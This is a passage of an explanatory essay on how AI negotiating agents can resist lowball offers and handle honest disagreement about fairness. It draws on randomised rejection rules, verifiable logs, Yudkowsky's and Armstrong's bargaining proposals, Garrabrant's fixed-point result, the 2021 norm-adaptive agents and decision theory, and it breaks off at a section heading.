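Telling the right odds from slightly generous ones takes far more evidence. An agent that accepted $4 nine times in ten would give the proposer $5.40 on average, more than an even split. To detect such an agent four times out of five, while wrongly flagging an agent that uses the right odds one time in twenty, a proposer would need a record of about 170 offers, and an agent that deters low offers will rarely receive that many.

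A fixed threshold is easier to check than a randomised rule, because one accepted offer below it, such as 4 dollars, proves that the agent has broken it. An agent that uses the randomised rule because it loses fewer deals needs a way to convince proposers that it follows the rule without relying on its past results.

Publishing the rule is a first step, but an agent can publish a tough rule and then ignore it. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, points out that a target gains by appearing firm whatever it plans to do, so others should believe it only to the extent that its signals of firmness are hard to fake. A public promise helps if breaking it damages the agent's credibility, and that requires someone to be able to detect the breach.

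Verifiable random draws make this possible. With the scheme described earlier, in which both sides contribute a secret number, the agent could publish a log of every unfair offer, the odds it set, both numbers and the outcome. Anyone could then recompute each draw and detect even one false decision immediately, which would eliminate the 17-offer problem.

An agent could omit from its log the deals in which it gave way, so each counterparty should get a signed receipt that it can publish. An operator could also have accomplices make low offers for the agent to reject, without anyone losing anything, so readers need to know who the counterparties were. Counterparties can also infer the agent's estimates from the odds. If the forklift owner knows that it would gain $2,700 from a sale at $8,700, and sees that the agent set its limit at 56%, it can work out that the forklift is worth about $9,000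 to the firm. Showing the log only to an auditor, or publishing it after a delay, would reveal less.

### One model behind many agents

A human negotiator who accepts an unfair offer damages mainly their own reputation. If 1,000 firms use agents that run on the same model, a proposer who gets one agent to accept $2 may expect the same from all of them. Suppose word spreads and the next offer to each firm falls from $5 to $2. The first firm gained $2 by accepting, but the 1,000 firms together lose $3,000 on their next deals alone. One agent's behavior is weaker evidence about the others if operators give their agents different instructions, but the proposer can test this by making low offers to other agents.

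When clients share a model, one client's rejection can also benefit the others. Take ten clients, each with δ = 0.3. If rejecting an offer of $2 would raise later offers to $5, each client's later gains would be worth about $1.29, less than the $2 it would lose by rejecting. If one rejection helps all ten, the total gain is almost $13, but the client that would lose the $2 would still rather accept and let another client's agent reject. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes resistance to threats as the same kind of public good, which everybody wants someone else to provide. The company that supplies the model could set one rule for all clients or compensate those whose agents reject, but a client might reasonably object to losing a deal for the sake of strangers.

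Software is also easy to probe. A counterparty can open many negotiations under different names, make offers and walk away before paying. It can find a fixed threshold between 0 and 10 dollars to the cent with ten offers, by halving the range each time. Finding the threshold does no harm if it is the fair share, and knowing the odds of a correctly set randomised rule doesn't help a proposer either. Probing is dangerous when it uncovers a mistake, such as a false excuse that the agent always believes or a product whose value it overestimates, because the counterparty can then use the mistake against every copy of the agent.

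A rejected counterparty can also return under a false name for another chance at acceptance. Asking for a deposit or proof of identity makes this harder, but honest newcomers must then provide it too.

One benefit of easy probing is that it could supply the evidence that real negotiations don't. A supplier could let counterparties make 170 low offers to a test copy of the agent in an afternoon. The counterparties would still have to trust that the copy in use follows the same rule, which they could confirm directly only by inspecting its code.

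### Partners who stay away

The break-even calculation assumed that a tough agent gets as many offers as a lenient one. If the agent's reputation raises offers to 5 dollars but a share a of counterparties avoids it, it earns 5(1 − a) dollars per potential deal. When offers started at 2 dollars, the agent comes out ahead as long as fewer than 60% of counterparties stay away. When they started at 4 dollars, losing 20% of counterparties cancels the gain.

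Nowak and colleagues paired players at random, so proposers could not avoid a responder known for rejecting low offers. Chang, Levinboim and Maheswaran, in *The Social Ultimatum Game*, objected to the random pairing and let proposers choose their partners. In their simulations, each player estimates the lowest offer each of the others would accept and usually makes its offer to one of the players with the lowest estimate. Proposers therefore tend to pass over a player known for rejecting low offers when another would accept less.

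All players in these simulations began by demanding 5 dollars out of 10 and adjusted their demands to the offers they received. Demands stayed close to 5 when players adjusted slowly and seldom tested lower offers. Adding one player that opened with a very low offer to everyone, and then kept undercutting, could make the others much more likely to accept unfair offers. Players maintained their demands better when they favoured partners who had made them offers before, because they formed lasting pairs. In one run with five players, the player left without a partner received few offers except tests of how little it would accept, and its demand fell sharply. Chang and colleagues wrote the rules these players followed, so the results don't show how many real buyers or sellers would avoid a tough agent.

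An agent with a fixed threshold would not lower its demands when counterparties avoid it, but it would still miss out on deals with them. Counterparties that intend to make fair offers have little reason to avoid it, unless it often overestimates the surplus and rejects their offers too.

### How others read a rejection

Whether a rejection helps or hurts an agent's reputation depends on how observers judge it. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) describes several norms for judging a player who decides whether to give up some payoff to help another. The game is simpler than bargaining, but the norms carry over if "bad standing" describes a proposer that has made an unfair offer, "refusing" means rejecting the offer and "helping" means accepting it.

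| Norm | Refusing a party in good standing | Refusing a party in bad standing | Helping a party in bad standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | bad | bad | good |
| Stern Judging | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad | bad |

An agent that uses the randomised rule rejects some unfair offers and accepts others. Image Scoring counts the rejections against it, Stern Judging counts the acceptances, and Shunning counts both. Only Simple Standing counts neither. A designer who doesn't control the norm can still publish the offer and the estimated surplus next to the agent's decision, so that observers can see how the proposer behaved. Otherwise they see only that the agent turned down money, which could be due to spite or a software fault.

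Some of these observers will be language models. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), models negotiated repeatedly in groups, and their stated criteria for trust gave the most weight to consistency and compromise. An agent that always follows its published odds could do well on consistency but still lose trust by refusing to compromise.

Other recent experiments cast doubt on whether language models respond to reputation as the theory requires. *CoopEval* (2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among models in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains at the others' expense by not cooperating. Reputation was much less effective than repeated play. Giving models more detailed information about a partner's past made cooperation slightly less likely, and the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners with no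 history. A proposer that responds to reputation this way might not raise its offer after reading that an agent rejects unfair ones.

Reputation can also change the form of bad behaviour. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) had language models act as experts who knew better than their customers which treatment was needed. When customers could see reputations, experts less often sold too little treatment or charged too much, but those told to care about total gains more often sold unnecessary treatment. None of these experiments tested rejected offers directly, so a designer who relies on reputation should first measure whether the agent's actual counterparties make better offers after a rejection.

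## When both sides mean to be fair but disagree

A counterparty that offers the agent less than its fair share may be following a different standard of fairness in good faith. When the buyer of the $5,000 car could pay at most $6,000, the seller could use the Nash solution to defend a price of $6,000, and the buyer could use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to defend $5,750. This is a *normative disagreement*, in which the parties follow different but defensible standards of fairness. The agent often can't distinguish such a disagreement from greed, because a greedy buyer can cite the same standard as an honest one.

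### What a small disagreement costs

Suppose a proposer sincerely believes it deserves $5.10 out of $10, and offers the agent $4.90. An agent with a fixed threshold of $5 always rejects the offer, so both sides lose the whole deal over ten cents. The randomised rejection rule caps the probability of acceptance at 5/5.10, so the agent rejects the offer only about 2% of the time.

The cost is the same if the agent makes the offer. It proposes an even split, which the other side considers ten cents too little. If the other side uses the same rule, it accepts with probability 4.90/5, which is also 98%.

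| Proposer thinks it deserves | It offers | Fixed threshold rejects | Randomised rule rejects | Average loss to both sides together under the randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.10 | 4.90 | 100% | 2% | 0.20 |
| 5.50 | 4.50 | 100% | 9% | 0.91 |
| 6.00 | 4.00 | 100% | 17% | 1.67 |
| 7.00 | 3.00 | 100% | 29% | 2.86 |

Small disagreements therefore cost almost twice the amount in dispute. In the car example, the buyer gains $2,250 at its own price and $2,000 at the seller's, so the seller can accept $5,750 up to 89% of the time. Together, the two sides lose an average of $333 in a dispute over $250. A seller that always accepted $5,750 would avoid this loss with honest buyers, but buyers who would have paid $6,000 would have a reason to quote the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution too.

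### Shrinking the deal

Yudkowsky's 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, handles such disputes mainly by making the deal smaller instead of gambling on it. In its four-round prisoner's dilemma, where the fair result is 12 points each and both sides get 8 without an agreement, the agent refuses even 11 points for itself and 13 for the other side. The other side may honestly think that is fair, but accepting would reward others for adjusting their idea of fairness in their own favour. (The 13 is only illustrative, since in this game the other side can get at most about 12.67 while the agent gets 11.)

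The agent accepts 10 points for itself and 11 for the other side, because both then get less than they would at the result the agent considers fair. The other side can accept for the same reason. It thinks 11 for the agent and 13 for itself would have been fair, so by its standard the agent has lost 1 point and it has lost 2.

A commenter on the post compared this with a gamble. If the agent accepts the 11 and 13 outcome 80% of the time, and both sides otherwise get 8, the averages are 10.4 and 12. Both are higher than 10 and 11, though the agent would have to accept slightly less often to leave the other side with less than 12. With a smaller deal, however, neither side risks ending up without a deal, and nobody has to check that a die roll was honest. But this works only if part of the deal can be removed. A seller can supply fewer boxes of paperclips but can't sell five sixths of a forklift.

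In its general form, the 2013 rule is a function f, where f(x) is the most the agent will let the other side have if the agent gets x. The function must be increasing, so that outcomes that are worse for the agent are also worse for the other side. Yudkowsky gives an example that starts with 100 each, then 98 for the agent and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98. The agent should stop well before the disagreement point if the split becomes too lopsided.

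For a $10 surplus with a fair share of $5, a simple version is

f(x) = 5 − k(5 − x),

where k is between 0 and 1. For each dollar the agent gets below $5, the other side must also give up at least k dollars. Yudkowsky's sequence has k = 0.5.

Suppose the counterparty honestly thinks it deserves $6 and the agent deserves $4, and it uses a function with the same slope. The two sides settle on the best outcome that both functions allow. Each side gets k/(1 − k) dollars less than the other thinks it deserves.

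| k | Agent gets | Counterparty gets | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.89 | 4.89 | 1.22 |
| 0.25 | 3.67 | 4.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

At k = 0.5, the waste grows quickly with the size of the disagreement. If the counterparty thought it deserved $7.50, the agent would get nothing and the deal would collapse.

### Giving each side what the other thinks fair

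In Stuart Armstrong's version, shown in the first row of the table (k = 0), each side gets the share that the other side thinks it deserves. The agent thinks the counterparty deserves $5, and the counterparty thinks the agent deserves $4, so the agent gets $4 and the counterparty gets $5. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one agent favours payoffs of 12 and 12 and the other favours 11 and 13, they would end up with 11 and 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11.

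Armstrong's version wastes only the disputed dollar, less than the $1.67 that the randomised rule loses on average. It takes a dollar from the counterparty alone, whereas the randomised rule sometimes destroys the agent's $4 along with the counterparty's money. Another commenter suggested giving the disputed money to a third party so that nothing is wasted. But the third party could secretly pay some of it back to one side, which would make exaggerated claims profitable again.

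Under Armstrong's version, neither side can raise its own payoff by claiming more, because its claim affects only what the other side gets. The main objection was that a counterparty could exploit this by declaring that the agent deserves only $2, and refusing to change its mind unless the agent agrees that the counterparty deserves $7. The counterparty loses nothing by making this threat or carrying it out. Participants in the discussion conceded the point, especially where the parties can negotiate over their standards, but noted that other systems are also vulnerable to such threats. One commenter thought an agent that reliably ignored blackmail would do best with no penalty at all.

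A flat function has another weakness if some agents in the market are pushovers. Suppose a share s of the agents that a counterparty meets accept whatever it claims, and the rest use slope k. By claiming $6 instead of $5, and bargaining as an honest believer in $6 would, the counterparty gains $1 from each pushover and loses k/(1 − k) dollars with each of the others. Claiming more pays if

s > (1 − s) × k/(1 − k), which simplifies to s > k.

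If k is zero, a single pushover is enough to reward exaggeration, but if k is 0.1, more than a tenth of the agents would have to be pushovers. Anthropic's shopkeeping model, which kept giving discounts to customers who asked, would have counted as a pushover. If two exaggerators each claim $6, they get at most $4 each and waste $2.

A designer therefore wants k to be a little higher than the likely share of pushovers. But each agent has a reason to set it lower when the disagreement is honest. With both slopes at 0.5, the agent in the table gets $3. If it alone lowers its slope to 0.1, it gets $3.42, because the counterparty gets more and so allows the agent more. As one commenter observed, two agents that choose their functions this way end up very close to Armstrong's version and lose almost all their protection against exaggerated claims.

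### A theorem about mutually acceptable outcomes

The examples so far assume that the two sides can find an outcome both will accept. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant proved in *Cooperative Oracles* that, under certain conditions, such an outcome exists for any finite number of players.

Garrabrant puts three conditions on each player's fair set, the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. Whatever the other players do, the player must have at least one response it finds acceptable. If two responses are acceptable, any mixture of them must be too. Finally, if the others' behaviour approaches a limit and the player's acceptable responses do too, the limiting response must also be acceptable. This prevents acceptable responses from disappearing after a tiny change in what the others do.

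Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one outcome that lies in every player's fair set, so each player's behaviour is an acceptable response to everyone else's. Selecting the outcomes in this group that are best for player 1, then the best of those for player 2, and so on, gives a result that is Pareto-optimal among the mutually acceptable outcomes, meaning that no other acceptable outcome helps one player without hurting another.

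Garrabrant illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. A sequel in the series gives the payoffs:

U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q.

Let p and q be how often players 1 and 2 cooperate. Each player gets 1 if both always cooperate and 0 if neither ever does. If each counts any outcome where the other gets more as exploitation, player 1 accepts only outcomes with p ≤ q and player 2 accepts only those with q ≤ p. Both therefore accept only outcomes with p = q, and the best of these is full cooperation.

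Now suppose each player thinks it deserves to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each then claims 1.1 for itself and allows the other 0.8. For every unit a player gets below 1.1, it also lowers the other's allowance by 0.1. Player 1 accepts an outcome if

U₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − U₁),

and player 2 applies the same test with the roles swapped. The best outcome both accept has each cooperating about 77% of the time and getting 0.77. They lose almost a quarter of what full cooperation would have paid because each claims a tenth more than an equal share.

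The theorem guarantees only an outcome that both players accept, which may not be a good one. If both players feel exploited unless they defect, mutual defection is the only outcome they accept. The theorem also doesn't protect players with careless standards. In Garrabrant's last example, player 2 always cooperates and considers that fair, so both players accept every outcome in which player 2 cooperates. All of these outcomes are Pareto-optimal, including one in which player 1 always defects and player 2 gets −1, and the procedure doesn't determine which one they choose.

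The sequel considers a bystander who can't act and whose utility is −U₁ − U₂. Adding this bystander makes every outcome Pareto-optimal, even mutual defection, because any improvement for the two players hurts the bystander. Garrabrant fixes this by having players ignore anyone whose choices don't affect them. A reader replied that the bystander would count again if it could give one of the players a tiny amount of utility. Garrabrant agreed and called better definitions of dependence the most interesting direction for future work. He later stopped working on the series because a co-author was turning it into a formal paper. Years later, another reader looked for the paper and couldn't find it.

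### Agents trained on different standards

Stastny and colleagues tested in 2021 whether learning agents overcome normative disagreement on their own. They had in mind two companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a standard. Most earlier research on cooperation between learning agents had used games with one obvious cooperative outcome, where this kind of disagreement doesn't show up.

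Their simplest game is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. Two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. The utilitarian standard favours Bach because the total is 5 instead of 4, while the egalitarian standard favours Stravinsky because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. If the players toss a shared coin to choose the concert, they average 3 and 1.5, which is the Nash solution. In a symmetric version, with payoffs of 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, the coin toss is an easy compromise because it treats both players alike without lowering the total payoff.

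The other new game is a variant of the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. In the original, a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but taking one of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2, so players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. In the variant, both players must step on a Cooperation coin together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can take a Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest combined score. Under a standard that also includes equality, the player who gains less may sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

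The researchers used two learning methods. An agent using LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other agent learns. An agent using amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat) learns to cooperate according to a chosen standard and to punish the other agent for departing from it. One set of amTFT agents learned the utilitarian standard, and the other learned an inequity-averse standard, which is the total reward minus a penalty for unequal rewards.

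Stastny and colleagues scored a pair of agents under each standard, on a scale from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best possible result. They kept the higher score, so a pair could do well by satisfying either standard. They then compared agents that had trained together (self-play) with agents that had trained separately (cross-play).

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents usually cooperated in cross-play too. In the asymmetric games, cross-play scores fell somewhat when the agents had learned the same standard and sharply when they had learned different ones. LOLA agents had no explicit standard, but in the concert game, agents from separate training runs had settled on different concerts, so they failed to meet when paired.

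In the Coin Game variant, the amTFT agents also punished honest disagreement, treating some of the other agent's moves as defection even though that agent was following an impartial standard. In the concert game, the agents didn't treat a different choice of concert as defection, but they had no way to respond to it, so each kept going to its own concert.

### Checking for disagreement before punishing

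Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a *norm-adaptive* policy, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. Their version gives the amTFT agent a list of acceptable standards. The agent starts with one and draws again from the list if the other agent seems to be following a different standard. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain as honest disagreement.

The cross-play scores in the Coin Game variant depended on which standards each player's list contained.

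| First player's list | Second player: utilitarian | Second player: inequity-averse | Second player: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian first player and an inequity-averse second player scored 0.12. Making the second player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first player flexible instead raised it to 0.91. When the players swapped standards, they scored 0.92 without any flexibility. A likely reason is that differing standards matter only when the inequity-averse player gains less from the Cooperation coin. That player then takes Disagreement coins, and the other player punishes it. A utilitarian who gains less leaves those coins alone, so the other player has no reason to punish it.

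The experiments used small neural networks in simple games, each with full information about the other's rewards. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including some in the concert game where agents meant to be utilitarian had learned the egalitarian outcome. The scores are poor evidence of how often commercial agents would clash, but better evidence that an agent can cooperate well with its own copies and still fail with an equally reasonable but unfamiliar agent. A designer therefore can't rely on self-play to find the problem.

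To adapt this method to price negotiations, an agent would need a way to recognise a standard from a few offers. It could ask the counterparty which standard it uses, then check whether the counterparty's offer follows from that standard and the known facts. For example, a buyer who cites the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but offers $5,500 is not following it. The agent can also check whether the buyer used the same standard in other deals where it would have cost the buyer money.

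### How flexibility becomes exploitable

An agent that accepts several standards lets the other side choose among them. Stastny and colleagues point out that an agent open to both the utilitarian and the inequity-averse standard follows the inequity-averse one whenever it meets an agent that accepts only that one. The seller that accepts both $6,000 and $5,750 for its car has the same problem.

The concert game shows what this means for the designers. Suppose that two flexible agents settle on each concert half the time, and ignore the rounds they lose while finding a match. The average payoffs, player 1's first, are then:

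| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 flexible | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| Player 1 insists on Bach | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Each designer does better by making its agent insist if the other agent is flexible, and by making it flexible if the other insists. This has the same structure as the game of Chicken, so the designers face a bargaining problem of their own. If neither can see what the other has chosen, there is an equilibrium in which each agent insists a third of the time. Both then insist in one pair out of nine, and those pairs never agree.

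Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on how well agents can do without becoming exploitable. Suppose player 1 always follows the Bach convention and player 2 always follows the Stravinsky convention, and each convention is an equilibrium when both follow it. Player 1 then gets at most 2, its payoff when both follow the Stravinsky convention. If it got more, it would gain by switching from the Stravinsky convention to the Bach convention while player 2 stayed with Stravinsky, so the Stravinsky convention wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 gets at most 1, its payoff when both follow the Bach convention.

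Those limits, 2 and 1, are what each side would get under the other side's preferred convention. Armstrong's version of the 2013 rule gives the same payoffs. The players could get them by attending each concert together a third of the time and missing each other the remaining third. An agent that does better than this against every convention must depart from equilibrium somewhere, which gives some counterparty a chance to exploit it.

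Unexploitable agents can also do much worse than the limit. Suppose each agent responds to any departure from its own convention by holding down the other's payoff forever. Agents that share a convention follow it perfectly, but when agents with different conventions meet, an honest disagreement turns into permanent mutual punishment. A designer should therefore give punishments an end date, or at least let the other side stop them by explaining itself.

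Combining flexibility with the randomised rejection rule removes the reward for insisting. Suppose player 1 considers the coin toss fair, which gives player 2 an average of 1.5, and player 2 insists on Stravinsky, which gives it 2. Player 1 can go along up to 1.5/2 = 75% of the time. Just below that limit, both players average just under 1.5, so player 2 would have done slightly better by accepting the coin toss. Player 1 would have got 2 by always giving in, so it gives up about half a point to make insisting unprofitable for player 2. If player 2 was honestly following the egalitarian standard, about a quarter of their concerts fail even though neither player acted in bad faith.

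How flexible an agent should be about a counterparty's standard of fairness depends on how easily the counterparty can switch to a more favourable one. Firms whose standards come from law or long-standing trade custom can't easily do that, so the agent can be more flexible with them. A counterparty that can change its software's stated principles between deals has an incentive to look for profitable ones. An agent could also accept only standards that the counterparty published before it knew which side of the deal it would be on.

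### Related experiments since 2025

No one seems to have used language models to repeat the 2021 experiments directly, but newer studies bear on parts of the argument. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) paired simulated agents in a game much like Bach or Stravinsky. One type of agent had no reason to change its behaviour even when it was earning nothing. It got its preferred outcome against every learning agent because the learners adapted to it. This supports the claim that stubborn agents can exploit flexible ones.

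A player may need only a little stubbornness to get the outcome it prefers. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) analyses players who explore other actions more often when their payoffs are low. In a game where each player gets 2 for meeting at its preferred place and 1 for meeting at the other's, equally demanding players spend most of their time at one place or the other. If one player acts as though all its payoffs were 0.1 lower, the pair spends nearly all its time at that player's preferred place in the long run. Such a small bias would be hard to notice, so an honest agent can't easily protect itself by watching for extreme demands.

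Language models also behave differently with other models than with their own copies. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 ordered pairings of models in four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, larger models that always cooperated with their own copies fell into mutual defection with a small model. In the coordination game, pairs that included the small model failed to take turns. When large models played each other, which one profited depended on its seat, though the experiment couldn't separate this effect from a preference for the first action listed. If a model's share depends on its seat, the model may not have a stable standard of fairness that a norm-adaptive counterparty could identify.

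Telling agents to be fair helps them agree. *Sharing the Road* (2026) had language models bargain over road space on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles. The models agreed in 99.26% of cases when both sides were told to be fair and in 31.85% when both were told to be aggressive. When only one side was told to be fair, the rate was 83.70% if that side was the automated vehicle and 54.81% if it was the human-driven one. But the two fair agents had the same general goal, so the result doesn't show how often agents would agree if one had utilitarian instructions and the other egalitarian ones.

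Models may avoid disagreement by splitting everything equally, even when their needs differ. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had models negotiate over shared resources for projects with different requirements. They asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. The models tended to settle on an equal division instead of asking what the other side needed. Two agents that share this habit will seldom disagree about fairness, but they may miss deals that both would prefer.

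*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) comes closer to testing conflicting standards. It uses a hospital triage problem in which utilitarian, egalitarian and other standards favour different allocations of beds, drugs and nursing time. One language model, given texts on a particular ethical framework, debated for three rounds with another that had either no such guidance or instructions to favour certain demographic groups. The final joint allocation sometimes met fairness criteria that neither model's own proposal had met. The other model's arguments moderated the biased models but did not fully convert them.

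The models were dividing resources among patients, so neither gained by insisting on its own standard, and the experiment provides little evidence about exploitation. But even the models with an assigned framework didn't consistently follow it. This inconsistency is a practical problem for designers, and one that the 2021 agents mostly didn't have. A counterparty might read the agent's published standard, see the agent propose something else, and reasonably conclude that it is acting in bad faith.

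Agents may be able to limit the damage from a disagreement about fairness without resolving it. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. These changes don't require the parties to agree on what is fair.

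## Counterparties that predict the rule, and ones that ignore it

Rejecting unfair offers costs an agent money, which it recovers only if its rule changes what counterparties offer. A *best-responding counterparty* knows or learns the agent's rule and makes the offer that earns the counterparty the most. A *committed counterparty* makes the same offer whatever the rule is. The table shows a responder's average earnings under each rule against four proposers with 10 dollars to divide.

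| Responder's rule | Best responder | Always offers 5 | Always offers 4 | Always offers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Fixed threshold | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomised rejection | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.33 | 0.56 |

The best responder offers 1 dollar to an agent that accepts everything and 5 dollars to an agent using either the randomised rule or the fixed threshold. The two fixed proposers always offer 4 dollars and 1 dollar, so rejecting their offers only loses money. Against the proposer that offers 4 dollars, the randomised rule loses 67 cents on average and the fixed threshold loses all 4 dollars.

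An agent that can't tell these proposers apart has to go by how common they are. Suppose a share b of proposers are best responders and the rest always offer 4 dollars. The randomised rule averages 5b + 3.33(1 − b), and accepting everything averages b + 4(1 − b). The randomised rule does better when

4b > 0.67(1 − b), which means b > 1/7.

The fixed threshold beats accepting everything only when best responders make up more than half of this group. Fair proposers don't affect either comparison, because every rule earns 5 dollars from them. If the committed proposers offer 1 dollar instead of 4, the randomised rule beats accepting everything when best responders make up more than a tenth of the group. Among whole-dollar offers, the required share is highest at 3 dollars, where it is about 18%.

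These figures assume that best responders can tell which rule they face, and that no proposer commits to a low offer in the hope that agents will accept it. Most of the dispute about the randomised rule concerns the second assumption.

### Refusing a proposer that can predict the refusal

Causal decision theory tells a responder to take 1 dollar, and Yudkowsky points out that evidential decision theory does too. An evidential agent picks the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Once it has seen the 1-dollar offer, refusing is no longer evidence that the offer will be higher, so the agent accepts. If two such agents each know how the other reasons, the proposer offers 1 dollar and the responder takes it.

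Logical decision theory protects a responder from 1-dollar offers, but it doesn't make the result fair. Yudkowsky describes a logical responder facing a causal proposer that can simulate the responder's reaction to every offer. The responder looks for a policy it can prove will earn it 10 dollars, then for one that will earn it 9. It finds that "reject anything below 9" works, because the proposer will predict the refusals and offer 9.

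When both players are logical agents, each could try this on the other. Yudkowsky offered the randomised rule as an informal answer to that case, and it also covers proposers. A proposer facing a responder who rejects anything below $9 can offer $5. It can also offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, so the responder averages $4.50.

It is less clear how much the choice of decision theory matters in practice. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that a causal agent can get the same advantages by committing in advance. One reader objected that if causal agents do best by committing to act like logical ones, then logical decision theory has won. DiGiovanni replied that a causal agent would commit only where the commitment can influence someone's prediction of it, so it would take the dollar if nobody could observe its rule.

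The choice of decision theory therefore matters to a designer mainly when the rule is hidden, since a logical agent might still refuse a proposer that could work out its reasoning. Training alone may not produce refusals. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 paper by Bell and colleagues, who found that under some assumptions a common type of reinforcement learning can only settle on the choices a causal agent would make in such problems.

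### Programs that read each other

Commitments are easiest to observe when each side is a program that can read the other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma from Yudkowsky's 2013 post, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If two designers each submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, both programs cooperate. A designer who switched to a program that always defects would get 2 instead of 3, because the other program would defect too.

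This is a *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs where neither designer could gain by replacing only their own program. It doesn't require logical decision theory because, as DiGiovanni stresses, one program reads the other and reacts, which is ordinary cause and effect.

Checking for identical code is brittle, since an extra blank line could cause mutual defection. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. In the discussion of *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, an essay on the limits of decision theories, one reader noted that two FairBots with enough computing power cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Another doubted that anyone could prove much about a realistic agent. A designer might get around this by separating out the code for the last step of a negotiation, which turns an offer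 and an estimated surplus into a chance of acceptance. That code can be a few lines long, so a counterparty could check it easily, but the surplus estimate would still come from a system that is harder to check.

A proposer's program that reads those few lines will find that no unfair offer earns more than a fair one, provided the agent estimates the surplus correctly. But a responder's program could equally reject anything below 9 dollars, and the proposer's best reply would be to offer 9. DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, the parties agree on the outcome they want and need a way to reach it, which programs that read each other can provide. In a bargaining problem, they want different outcomes, and being able to make credible commitments doesn't determine which one they should choose.

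### A rock with 9 dollars painted on it

The same essay gives an extreme example of a committed counterparty. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets what it named, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a logical agent and the other is a rock with "$9" painted on it. The agent can't change the rock's number, so it names $1, and the rock gets $9. A second logical agent in the rock's place would average at most $5, because the game treats both players alike.

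*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* extends this to any agent. If an agent always names 1 against the $9 rock, the rock earns 9 dollars, while a copy of the agent in the rock's place would average at most 5. If the agent sometimes names more than 1, it averages less than a dollar against the rock, and a second rock with "$1" painted on it would earn more. So for every agent, there is some game in which a painted rock would earn more than the agent would.

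A designer can't easily exploit this by building a rock, because the logical agent in the example gives way only to a natural rock and would refuse one made for the purpose. Some readers thought this made the game an unfair test, because it rewards players for their history instead of their choices. Another reader observed that a natural rock has no use for 9 dollars, so if someone is waiting to collect the money, that person is the real counterparty.

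Under the 2024 extension of the randomised rule to threats, the agent should respond to the offer and ignore how it arose. In the rock's game, the agent would name 1 just under five times in nine. Whoever placed the rock would then average just under 5 dollars, slightly less than by asking for a fair share. Yudkowsky gives similar advice to a proposer facing a robot whose code rejects everything below 9 dollars. The proposer should offer 9 at most 55% of the time, because otherwise a counterparty that can rewrite itself would become such a robot.

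Yudkowsky limits this advice to robots that somebody designed. Nobody should turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. A reader of the 2024 extension gave the example of a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car. The driver should swerve, and should also swerve for an animal that can't predict what drivers do. But if an agent yields to anything that can't predict it, counterparties gain by appearing unable to predict the agent, or by never thinking about it.

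The answer was that the driver should swerve if swerving doesn't affect how many boulders come, and hold firm to the extent that swerving brings more of them. This is sensible, but it means the agent can no longer ignore where an offer came from, because it needs to know whether anyone chose the offer with agents like it in mind.

For ordinary prices, a designer can use the break-even share of one in seven. A company may send staff who can offer only 4 dollars and cannot change the offer. The staff are committed, but the company chose their instructions and can rewrite them after seeing what agents accept, so it counts as a best responder even if it reacts months later. A buyer whose own customers will pay no more than a certain price is closer to the boulder.

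### Commitments made in ignorance of each other

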